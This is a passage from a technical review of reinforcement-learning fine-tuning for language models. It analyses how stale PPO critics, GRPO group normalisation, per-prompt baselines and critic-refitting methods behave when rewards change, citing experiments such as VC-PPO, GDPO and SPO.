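The best evidence that a critic can cause a later fall comes from runs with fixed rewards. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using PPO with $\lambda=0.95$. Soon after training began, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward function had not changed, so there was no immediate fall from a reward shift. The verifier checked only the final answer, so short responses had no obvious scoring advantage.

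Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic's starting weights, which came from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses, and it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores the further they are from completion. When it serves as a critic, its prediction therefore rises as the response gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same, and each rise produces a positive TD error. They found that the resulting advantages were most positive for the earliest tokens and concluded that this bias made the policy write shorter responses.

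This critic had never been accurate for its task, so it was not strictly stale. But like a stale critic after a ranking shift, it had learned a different target from the one it needed to predict, and bootstrapping passed its errors on to the policy. Its errors followed the same pattern in nearly every response, whereas a stale critic's errors may vary more between prompts and partly cancel out.

The proposed solution, VC-PPO, makes two changes. Before PPO begins, value pretraining freezes the policy and trains the critic on the rewards that policy receives. PPO then uses decoupled GAE, with $\lambda=1$ for the critic only. After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

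The improvement from 5.6% to 49.0% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) reported in the paper's summary compares runs with different context lengths. The 5.6% comes from runs with an 8,000-token context, and the 49.0% comes from a run with 16,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the results table lists 48.8% for VC-PPO and 38.9% for GRPO. The 8,000-token runs allow a fairer comparison.

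| Method, 8,000-token context | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

GRPO's result shows that the task did not make collapse inevitable. The separate contribution of value pretraining is less clear, because the table has no run with decoupled GAE alone. The run without decoupled GAE has the same AIME accuracy as a run that used $\lambda=1$ for both policy and critic, and the two match on two of the three other scores. If these are the same run, it differs from ordinary PPO in both the critic's starting point and $\lambda$.

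With a pretrained critic, some bootstrapping helped. Accuracy was 34.3% at a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The results of Ahmadian and colleagues and of DeepSeek-AI instead favoured $\lambda=1$. The settings that worked best with a well-fitted critic and fixed rewards are therefore among those most exposed to a stale critic after a ranking shift.

The amount of value pretraining also mattered. After 100 PPO steps, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as the critic learning the range of the rewards, and the slow stage as it learning which tokens improve the outcome. A stale critic might likewise correct a level shift quickly and a ranking shift slowly. The slow stage had a large effect on final accuracy, so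 a brief warm-up that fixes only the average prediction may not be enough.

These results are further evidence against the paper's argument, discussed earlier, that bootstrapping from an arbitrary value function adds no bias. If it added none, the critic's starting weights could not have systematically pushed the policy towards shorter responses.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports a much weaker effect of critic initialisation. Its experiments trained a chat model with PPO, starting the critic either from a reward model or from the supervised model with a new output layer. The runs differed early in training but converged to similar results. Pretraining the critic made optimisation more stable, and the report recommends it. It suggests that the early fluctuations occurred because the critic was still learning and the policy had no consistent direction, which fits a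 poor initial critic delaying training without lasting harm.

Several differences could explain why the chat model recovered and the mathematics model did not. The chat runs penalised drift from the reference model, which would resist a shift towards very short responses, while Yuan and colleagues used no such penalty. Chat responses are also usually shorter than long mathematical solutions, so a larger share of their tokens are close enough to the end for the observed reward to correct the critic's errors. The chat runs also used a reward model, so a critic initialised from that model's weights began on roughly the right scale.

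*EasyPPO* tests the critic's role more directly, again with fixed rewards. On a set of coding problems, it compared PPO runs with and without a change to the critic's loss that gives less weight to prompts with highly variable rewards. Without the change, the policy's performance dropped and later recovered when the critic took one step per batch, but collapsed permanently when the critic took four smaller steps. With the change, the policy kept its gains under both step schedules. Only the critic's training differed between these runs, so that training can affect both how far performance falls and whether it recovers.

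The number of runs is small. In a separate comparison of the full EasyPPO method with its strongest baseline on these problems, two of three baseline runs collapsed and none of the three EasyPPO runs did. If two of the six runs would have collapsed under either method, both would land in the baseline group by chance one time in five. The critic's errors also came from noisy training on current rewards, so the result supports the claim that a bad critic lowers reward but doesn't show whether a stale critic does.

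A critic can also improve because the policy has failed. In one baseline of the EasyPPO experiments, the critic's explained variance came close to 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because a collapsed policy's rewards are easier to predict. A correlation between critic error and reward is therefore weak evidence that the critic caused the reward to change.

In the terminal-task project described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that the reward stayed flat even when the critic improved greatly. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, they raised the critic's learning rate from 10 times the policy's to 20 times, and the critic's explained variance rose from −39 to +0.11. At $\lambda=1$, the setting in their main run, this would reduce the variance of the advantages from about 40 times the variance of the returns to 0.89 times.

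This result is evidence against the idea that a better critic always leads to a higher reward, but it may have little bearing on recovery. Yang and colleagues responded by looking for problems in their training data. If the tasks gave the policy little to learn from, even a perfect critic could not have raised the reward much.

### Causes that do not involve the critic

Dips also occur in GRPO when the rewards stay the same. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO was generally less stable than PPO, and its performance often collapsed briefly before recovering by the end of training. In one PPO run, the policy moved almost entirely to a solution format that had been less accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell.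 If the reward had changed shortly before one of these drops, the change would have looked like the cause.

Recovery can be delayed under either algorithm if the policy's responses lose variety, because a policy cannot learn that a method now earns more if it almost never tries that method. In the example of X and Y, the average update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing X. This product is 0.25 when the policy uses both methods equally and about 0.01 when it chooses X 99% of the time, so recovery would start about 25 times more slowly in the second case. Only about 8% of groups of eight responses would then contain any attempt at Y. Wolf and colleagues blame this kind of narrowing for their policies' failure to recover.

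The penalty for drifting from the reference model slows recovery if the new rewards favour responses unlike the reference model's. It can help if the new rewards no longer favour a trick the policy has learned, because it pulls the policy back towards responses that do not use the trick. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports experiments in which several ways of limiting the policy's updates led to convergence, but only penalties based on drift or entropy kept training stable for long. Someone comparing PPO and GRPO with different penalties could therefore mistake an effect of the penalty for an effect of the critic.

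The optimiser also carries information from the old rewards. Adam moves the parameters along a running average of past gradients, which usually keeps 90% of its previous value at each step. After a reward change, gradients from the old objective still make up 90% of the average at the first step and about half of it at the seventh. The error of a critic with $\eta=0.1$ that takes one step per batch decays at the same rate, so the timing of a dip may not be enough to tell which of them caused it. The effect of the old gradients should be strongest if the policy was still improving steadily when the rewards changed. If the policy had already levelled off, they would mostly cancel.

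Adam also divides each step by a running average of the squared gradients, and this average changes more slowly. Yang and colleagues set it to keep 98% of its previous value at each step, so gradients from before the rewards change still have about half the weight after 34 steps. If the gradients become much smaller after the change, the steps will be too small for a while, and recovery will be slow under both PPO and GRPO.

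Finally, the new task may be harder to learn. A policy that rarely succeeds produces few successes to learn from, and its reward may settle at a lower level even with perfect advantages. This difficulty affects both the initial drop and the recovery, so a slow recovery alone does not show that the critic is the cause.

### An experiment that would isolate the critic

A direct test would train one policy and its critic on the old rewards, save both along with the optimiser's state, and start every run from that checkpoint. Each run would then switch to the new rewards, using the same prompts, number of responses per prompt and drift penalty. For example, both PPO and GRPO might use batches of 64 prompts with eight responses each.

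The most informative comparison is between PPO with the stale critic and PPO with a refitted one. Experimenters would refit the critic by freezing the policy and training the critic on responses scored with the new rewards until its mean error and explained variance stop improving. They should report results both with and without counting these extra responses toward the training total. Running both versions at $\lambda=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$ would show whether bootstrapping makes staleness worse. In these runs, the critic's targets should use only observed rewards, so that changing $\lambda$ does not also change how fast the critic learns.

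The derivations predict different results depending on how the reward changes. The predictions below assume that responses are long, that the loss is not divided by response length, and that PPO's advantages are not normalised over the batch.

| Version | Same level shift for all responses | Ranking shift |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0.95, stale critic | Temporary bias in response length | Later fall and delayed recovery |
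| PPO, λ = 0.95, refitted critic | No effect from staleness | No effect from staleness |
| PPO, λ = 1, stale critic | Extra noise | Extra noise |
| PPO, λ = 1, refitted critic | No effect from staleness | No effect from staleness |
| GRPO | No critic | No critic |

Each version also needs a control run with unchanged rewards, because performance falls in some runs even without a change. Repeating the experiment with the optimiser's running averages reset at the switch would separate their effect from the critic's. Using checkpoints from early and late in training would show how much the loss of variety matters.

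The measurements must be precise enough to detect a small later fall. With 512 responses and a success rate of 0.4, the measured mean reward has a standard deviation of about 0.02 from chance alone, which could hide a fall of that size. With 5,000 responses to a fixed set of test prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.007. Before the first update, the experimenters would measure the old policy's reward on these prompts under both reward functions to find the immediate fall. They would then test again every few updates. They would also need several seeds, because more test responses cannot reduce the differences between training runs.

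If PPO dips more than GRPO with the stale critic but not with the refitted one, staleness is the likely cause. If PPO dips just as much with both critics, something else must explain the difference from GRPO, such as a critic that fits badly however long it trains.

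## What group normalisation removes and what it leaves

GRPO's baseline is the mean of the same rewards used in the update, so it cannot lag behind a change in rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also keeps the advantages the same size when the reward scale changes. Both steps have drawbacks, and other parts of a GRPO run still reflect the old rewards.

### Why level and scale shifts cancel

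Suppose a retrained reward model changes every reward $R_i$ in a group to $aR_i+b$, with $a>0$. If the old rewards had mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new ones have mean $a\bar R+b$ and standard deviation $a\sigma$. The new advantage is

$$\hat A_i'=\frac{(aR_i+b)-(a\bar R+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}=\hat A_i$$

Subtracting the mean removes $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $a$. Most implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only if $a\sigma$ is nearly as small as that constant.

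Conversely, if two sets of rewards give a group the same nonzero advantages, one set must equal $a$ times the other plus $b$. Level and scale shifts therefore leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, while any other change in the rewards alters them. The table shows this for four responses to one prompt.

| Change | New rewards | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 |
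| All lower by 0.5 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | Same | Same |
| All doubled | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | Same | −0.6, −0.2, +0.2, +0.6 |
| Order reversed | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.1, −0.3 |

Because GRPO normalises each group separately, $a$ and $b$ can differ between prompts. A retrained reward model might add 3 points to every score on one prompt and subtract 10 on another. Normalising PPO's advantages over the batch removes only the average of these offsets, while GRPO removes each one exactly. Any other constant shared by a whole group cancels too, as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) points out for a related method. Subtracting a stale critic's prediction for the prompt from all the group's rewards before normalising would therefore have no effect.

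### When the success rate falls to 0.4

In the earlier example, the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.4. If GRPO samples ten responses on the first batch after the change and four succeed, the group mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so successes get an advantage of +1.22 and failures −0.82. PPO with a correct critic would get the same values after batch normalisation.

If a stricter grader caused the fall, some responses that used to pass now fail. This changes how the responses rank, so their advantages should change too. Under GRPO, the newly failing responses get negative advantages immediately.

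The same is true of the example in which a new grader reverses the success rates of methods X and Y. Suppose that, in a group of eight solutions, one of the four using X succeeds and three of the four using Y succeed. The average advantage is −0.5 for X and +0.5 for Y. The early token that determines the method therefore gets an advantage with the right sign on average, however long the response is, unlike in PPO with $\lambda=0.95$ and a stale critic.

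### Sampling, centring and scaling

Sampling several responses per prompt and subtracting their mean reward is enough to keep the baseline from lagging when the reward level shifts. Dr. GRPO and RLOO therefore also avoid this lag, even though they do not divide by the standard deviation.

A baseline can also be up to date with only one response per prompt. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two baselines, the mean reward of the current batch, with one response to each of 128 problems, and each problem's own mean reward, with four responses to each of 32 problems. Neither method divided by the standard deviation, and both used the same model, data and loss. The batch mean led by an average of 0.43 percentage points over 30 evaluations on competition mathematics, but the group mean led by 0.22 over the last seven.

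The batch mean ignores differences in difficulty between prompts, but these were limited in this test because the problems had initial success rates between 20% and 80%. If those rates were evenly spread, using the batch mean would add about 0.03 to the mean squared advantage, while using the mean of three other responses to the same problem would add about 0.07. The batch-mean version also covered four times as many problems per update. The group mean should do better with a wider range of difficulty, or when a reward change affects some prompts much more than others.

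Dividing by the standard deviation is partly redundant, because the optimiser already adjusts for scale. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove this for AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies the centred advantages, and therefore the gradients, by the same constant. AdamW divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so the constant cancels.

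The proof assumes that AdamW's own stabilising constant is negligible and that the loss contains no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Larger rewards make such a penalty relatively weaker. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows that multiplying the reward by $\alpha$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight by $\alpha$. GRPO's division prevents this when the rewards are rescaled, because it keeps the advantages unchanged.

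The proof also assumes that the same scaling applies from the first step. If it starts partway through a run, AdamW's averages still contain gradients of the old size. Suppose all rewards shrink to a tenth, the gradients are otherwise unchanged, and the two averages keep 90% and 98% of their values at each step. Dr. GRPO's steps would then be about a sixth of their normal length after 40 steps and would recover to only 60% after 200. GRPO's steps would not change. AdamW also cannot correct a scale shift that differs between prompts, so under Dr. GRPO a prompt whose rewards double counts twice as much in the update.

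### Noise in the group mean

A group mean is up to date but imprecise. For rewards of 0 and 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the group size, so halving it takes four times as many responses. At $p=0.4$, the standard deviation is 0.24 for groups of 4, 0.17 for groups of 8 and 0.12 for groups of 16.

If the stale critic's error in the example shrinks by a tenth with each update, it falls from 0.5 to below 0.17 after about ten updates. After that, a critic with no other source of error would be a more accurate baseline than the mean of eight responses.

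The error in the group mean adds little noise to the gradient. With RLOO, which matches Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor, the mean squared advantage is $1+1/(G-1)$ times what it would be with a perfect baseline. For groups of eight and $p=0.4$, the mean squared advantage rises from 0.24 to 0.27, while the stale critic initially raises it to 0.49.

With larger groups, a batch of the same size also holds fewer prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares sampling one response to each of many prompts with sampling eight responses to each of an eighth as many prompts, using equally good baselines. The gradient was noisier with fewer prompts.

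### Groups with identical rewards

A group gives no signal if its responses all succeed or all fail, which happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 1.7% | 0.03% | Almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

A moderate fall in the success rate can therefore give GRPO more to learn from. With groups of eight, a fall from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the share of informative groups from 57% to 98%, while a fall to 0.05 lowers it to 34%.

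In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using groups of eight responses. The share of responses in groups without a signal rose from about 60% to over 80% during training.

Xu and Ding treat such groups as a source of noise separate from the noise in the baseline, but for RLOO the factor of $1+1/(G-1)$ already accounts for their noise at any success rate. At a success rate of 0.05, even a perfect baseline would give each failure an advantage of only −0.05, so a group of eight failures would contribute little. The main problem is that successes are rare, which also slows PPO at $\lambda=1$. With a correct critic, 95% of PPO's expected gradient at this success rate comes from the successes.

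GRPO stalls when batches contain no successes. With 64 prompts and eight responses each, a success rate of 0.05 gives about 22 informative groups per batch. At 0.001, 60% of batches would contain no successes. A critic might help if it had learned to assign higher values to partial progress and PPO used a lower $\lambda$, but a stale critic would assign higher values to progress towards the old goal.

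One remedy, dynamic sampling, generates responses until a prompt has at least one success and one failure. Xu and Ding calculate the expected number of responses this takes:

$$\mathbb E[N]=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

Getting at least one success and one failure on a prompt takes an average of about 3 responses at a success rate of 0.4, 20 at 0.05 and 100 at 0.01, so a reward change that sharply lowers success rates greatly increases the sampling needed for each useful group. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) instead generates a few pilot responses to each prompt and uses the remaining budget mostly on prompts with mixed results. Because it estimates success rates with the current policy and rewards, it can redirect the budget as soon as the rewards change.

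The method in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) keeps sampling on prompts with no correct response, up to a limit, and then substitutes a correct response from an earlier training step. If the grader has changed since then, the stored response may no longer be correct, so the system would have to score it again.

### How division reweights prompts

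*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes several such algorithms as having the same baseline on average, a prompt's success rate, but weighting prompts differently. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's expected update for a prompt is a positive weight times the gradient of its success probability. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore changes how much a prompt counts but not the average direction of its update. The result assumes that responses are sampled from the current policy and that there is no clipping.

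For very large groups, the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ for each prompt instead of $p$. Smaller groups reweight prompts less. The table shows each weight relative to that of a prompt with a success rate of 0.5. Prompts with success rates $p$ and $1-p$ have the same weight.

| Success rate | GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, very large groups | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
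| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 5.03 | 1 |

The effect is limited in groups of eight because the most uneven group that still provides a learning signal has one success or one failure. The standard deviation of its rewards is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. If a stricter grader lowers a prompt's success rate from 0.5 to 0.05, GRPO's weight for that prompt rises by a third. A developer who wants to maximise the average success rate may not want this increase.

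With graded scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify trivial differences. A group in which half the responses score 8.00 and half 8.01 gets the same advantages as one in which half score 8 and half 9. If a retrained reward model's scores for a group now differ only by noise, GRPO turns that noise into a full-sized update.

### Several rewards in one sum

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for correctness and one for format. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that normalising the sum can hide useful differences. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. Total rewards of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (with $G-1$ in the standard deviation). So if one response meets neither goal, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both.

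Groups with rewards (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) get the same normalised advantages by the invariance proved above, because doubling (0, 1) gives (0, 2) and adding 1 gives (1, 2). Normalisation therefore removes intended differences in reward size along with unwanted changes in level and scale. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that different trade-offs between rewards get the same advantage if their weighted sums are equal.

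GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results, so (0, 2) gives −1.41 and +1.41. It then normalises over the batch to keep the overall size of the advantages steady. If one reward changes level or scale, GDPO's advantages stay the same. Under GRPO, doubling only the format reward changes the advantages because it changes which responses have the highest total.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with five runs per method.

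| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Removing the division prevented the model from learning the format. This may be because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so groups whose responses differed only in format produced small advantages, which the division would have enlarged. If so, the division helped by rebalancing the two goals, not by preventing lag.

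Like GRPO, GDPO can amplify trivial differences. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models master some rewards sooner than others, after which the remaining differences in those rewards are mostly noise. In one of its examples, a response scores 0.04 on a goal where the other three score zero, but 0.03 below average on a goal that the model has nearly mastered. GRPO gives this response an advantage of zero and gives +1.63 to another that only benefited from noise. In a second example, GDPO enlarges noise of ±0.05 to ±1.41, close to the 1.73 it gives a real improvement.

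SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the current batch. It keeps no statistics from earlier steps, so the weights adapt at once when rewards change. However, adding a constant to every score also changes a reward's weight, which should not happen because the differences between responses stay the same. For example, if a reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, adding 1 to every score lowers its coefficient of variation from 0.4 to 0.13, and its weight falls.

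SAW's measured gains were modest. On tool calling with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% and GDPO's from 33.82% to 34.02%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues also found GDPO slightly worse than GRPO, at 35.58% against 36.27%, so separate normalisation does not always help. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still combines the rewards before the update, which lets conflicting goals interfere with each other.

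### What still lags in GRPO

The old gradients in the optimiser's running averages matter more when the new rewards provide no signal to oppose them. Fontana and colleagues calculate how long AdamW's steps are after clipping reduces the gradient to zero. If its two running averages keep 90% and 95% of their values at each step, the first step without a gradient is 92% as long as the last step with one, and the fifth is 66% as long.

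The same calculation applies if a harsh reward change leaves every group without a signal. GRPO's advantages would then all be zero, which correctly reflects the new rewards. But without a drift penalty, a long run of such batches would still move the policy further in the direction set by the old rewards, by about 12 times the length of the last normal step.

A reference model can lag too. Many runs keep it frozen, but *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) moves it towards the current policy at regular intervals. After a reward change, a reference updated this way still resembles a policy trained on the old rewards, and the penalty pulls the current policy back towards it until later updates replace the old behaviour.

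Asynchronous training uses some responses from older policies, and grouping makes those responses more out of date. GRPO cannot compute advantages for a prompt until the slowest response in its group finishes, and Bai and colleagues note that the responses that finished early grow older in the meantime. In a simulation by Xu and Ding, most responses took less than 133 seconds, but one group waited 508 seconds for its slowest response.

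If the reward function changes during that wait, the group may contain both old and new scores, and the invariance proof no longer applies. In the earlier example, where scores fall from 10 or 11 to 8 or 9, a group with equal numbers of all four scores has a mean of 9.5. A worse response scored 10 under the old function gets a centred advantage of +0.5, while a better one scored 9 under the new function gets −0.5. The system would have to rescore the whole group or discard it.

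### Running baselines for individual prompts

Some methods avoid groups by remembering how well the policy has done on each prompt. Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), the method in the paper by Xu and Ding, samples one response per prompt and keeps a running estimate $\hat v$ of the prompt's success rate. After each reward $r$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat v_{\text{new}}=\hat v+\eta\,(r-\hat v)$$

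SPO computes the advantage $r-\hat v$ before this update, which keeps the gradient unbiased, and then normalises the advantages over the batch. Because SPO samples one response per prompt, it can cover 2,048 prompts with 2,048 responses, while GRPO with groups of eight would cover 256.

Like a critic, the running estimate can become stale. SPO discounts old results faster when the policy has changed a lot since the prompt last appeared, but not when only the rewards have changed. In Xu and Ding's settings, the estimate effectively averages over 8 to 25 past responses, for a long-run $\eta$ between 0.125 and 0.04. After a reward change, the error would take about 5 visits to the prompt to halve at the fastest setting and 17 at the slowest. If each prompt returned every eight updates, that would be about 40 to 140 updates.

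SPO keeps a separate value estimate for each prompt, so unlike a critic, it cannot apply what it learns from one prompt to others. Errors that remain in these estimates after batch normalisation add noise but not bias, because SPO does not bootstrap within a response.

SPO also uses the estimates to choose prompts, with a sampling weight proportional to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05$. If a prompt's success rate falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the outdated estimate gives it a weight of about 0.15 instead of 0.55. SPO then selects the prompt less than a third as often as it should, which delays the observations that would correct the estimate.

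With fixed rewards, SPO and GRPO had similar mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, at 56.0% and 55.7%. SPO's lead was larger, 63.8% to 60.4%, when Xu and Ding took the most common answer from 32 attempts.

One ablation of SPO suggests that a wrong baseline can cause a dip in performance and a lasting loss even without bootstrapping. SPO normally starts its estimates from eight responses per prompt. Without that step, performance dipped early in training, then recovered but did not reach the level of the full method. However, the baseline was wrong because it had no data, not because the rewards had changed.

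In another comparison, SPO did better than A\*-PO, which calculates its baseline before training and never updates it. This may be because the policy moved away from the one that produced the fixed estimates. The two methods also use different training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

*BASIS* (2026) scores several responses per prompt before training, then uses the current batch to adjust the resulting value estimates. Because the same batch also trains the policy, this can bias the estimates. Choosing the adjustment from the previous batch avoids that bias but introduces a one-step lag. After a change of grader, developers could also rescore the stored responses without generating new ones, although those responses would still come from the original policy.

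## Ways to keep a critic current

GRPO has no critic that can lag behind a reward change. Developers who want a critic can help it catch up faster or limit how much its errors affect the policy. None of the experiments below changed the reward function partway through a run. They tested these methods on critics that fitted badly or had to follow an improving policy, so the methods' effects after a reward change have to be calculated. The closest to a direct test is Yang and colleagues' terminal-task project, where the critic had two rounds of responses to adjust to a new reward function, but one run cannot show how much this helped.

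### Normalising the critic's targets

PopArt, a method from 2016, deals with changes in the level and scale of rewards. The critic learns to predict normalised returns, and PopArt converts its output back into reward units with a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$V_\phi(s)=\sigma\left(w^\top h(s)+b\right)+\mu$$

Here $h(s)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of its final layer. After each batch, PopArt updates its statistics from the new targets $\hat V$, with a step size $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

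$$\mu'=(1-\kappa)\mu+\kappa\,\text{mean}(\hat V),\qquad \nu'=(1-\kappa)\nu+\kappa\,\text{mean}(\hat V^2),\qquad \sigma'=\sqrt{\nu'-\mu'^2}$$

On its own, this update would change every prediction. PopArt compensates by adjusting the final layer:

$$w'=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Substituting these values into the first formula gives the same $V_\phi(s)$ as before, for every state.

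Suppose a reward model gives responses scores of 10 or 11, equally often, and a retrained one gives the same responses 20 or 24. The old mean and standard deviation are 10.5 and 0.5, and the new ones are 22 and 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\kappa=1$, so the statistics come only from the new batch. The table shows two prompts, one slightly harder than average and one slightly easier.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
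|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the change | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Correct prediction after the change | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| PopArt, after updating its statistics | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| The same update without the compensation | 20.8 | 23.2 |

PopArt leaves the stale predictions unchanged, while the version without compensation corrects them all at once. Compensation is useful when the statistics move for another reason, such as a harder mix of prompts, or when the reward change affects only some prompts. Without it, a change to prompt A's rewards would make a correct prediction for prompt B wrong. A developer who knows that all rewards have changed by the same formula could skip the compensation for that update.

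PopArt helps during the training that follows. Adam's steps depend little on the size of the error, but a step that changes the normalised output by 0.01 moves the prediction by $0.01\sigma$, which in the example is 0.005 before the change and 0.02 after it. A level shift also speeds up learning for a while, because the running statistics mix old and new returns, which raises $\sigma$. If all scores fall by 10 and $\kappa=0.1$, $\sigma$ rises from 0.5 to about 3 after one batch. PopArt does nothing specific about ranking shifts, and Andrychowicz and colleagues' mixed results with normalised targets suggest that it can also do harm.

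Limiting the critic's output is another way to control its level. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* passes the network's raw output $z$ through a function that cannot leave the reward range:

$$V_\phi(s)=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan z\right)$$

The paper tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should reach a reward of nearly 1. At $\lambda=0.99$, an ordinary critic predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and training was unstable. With the limit, the reward approached 1.

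If rewards stay between 0 and 1, the limit also caps a stale critic's error at 1. But if a retrained reward model uses a different range, the critic cannot represent the new values until someone changes $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. Changing these limits rescales every prediction at once, like the uncompensated update in the table. The critic also responds slowly near the limits. At a prediction of 0.9, a small change in $z$ has only a tenth of the effect it has at 0.5, so a critic that had learned a success rate of 0.9 would be slow to start moving towards 0.4.

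The same recipe stops normalising advantages over the batch. Advantages should shrink as the policy approaches the best possible reward, and dividing by their standard deviation scales the remaining noise up into full-sized updates. This is a good reason to stop normalising when the reward is fixed, but normalising also subtracts the batch mean, which removes a uniform level shift at $\lambda=1$. Subtracting the mean without dividing would still remove that shift. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* objects that subtraction can turn small positive advantages negative, although after a uniform rise in rewards many of those positive advantages would be errors.

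### Refitting the critic

After rewards change suddenly, developers can freeze the policy and train only the critic until its predictions match the new rewards. Pan and colleagues did this at the start of training on FrozenLake and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training the critic for 200 steps before the first policy update. In a separate test, they trained the policy from the start but replaced the critic's predictions with the batch's mean reward for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and 25 on FrozenLake, while the critic kept learning. Both methods made learning faster and steadier than in ordinary PPO.

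Warming up the critic does not always help. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* found no benefit on its 1,460 problems. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a large one: its 32-billion-parameter model scored 60 on the 2024 AIME with value pretraining but 11 without it. The *VAPO* critic was initialized from a reward model, as was the critic in Yuan and colleagues' collapsed runs.

Pausing policy updates while the critic trains prevents the policy from learning the wrong thing, but it also delays learning. In the example of methods X and Y at $\lambda=0.95$, a critic that removes a tenth of its error per update leaves the policy about 20 updates behind. If the policy first waits $n$ updates while the critic trains, the total delay is about $n+20\times0.9^n$.

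| Length of pause | Updates that favour the worse method | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 20 updates |
| 7 updates | 0 | 17 updates |
| 14 updates | 0 | 19 updates |
| 22 updates | 0 | 24 updates |

A pause of seven updates avoids the later fall in reward but shortens the delay by only three updates. Pausing until the critic's error has fallen by 90% takes longer than not pausing at all. Refitting the critic is more attractive if it does not need new responses. Because the last few batches come from nearly the same policy, developers could rescore them with the new reward function and train the critic on them straight away. They could also set the policy's $\lambda$ to 1 until the critic has caught up, which removes the bias without a pause but adds noise.

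Another option is to keep training both networks but update the critic more often. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes several critic updates for each policy update, because an inaccurate critic can lead to destructive policy updates. If each of four critic updates removed 10% of the remaining error, together they would remove 34%, and the critic would correct 90% of a jump within 6 policy updates instead of 22. This assumes that every update brings new information, but repeated passes over the same responses also make the critic fit the noise in their outcomes. The method also freezes the critic's attention layers, which makes the critic more stable but might slow its adaptation if the new reward depends on different features of a response.

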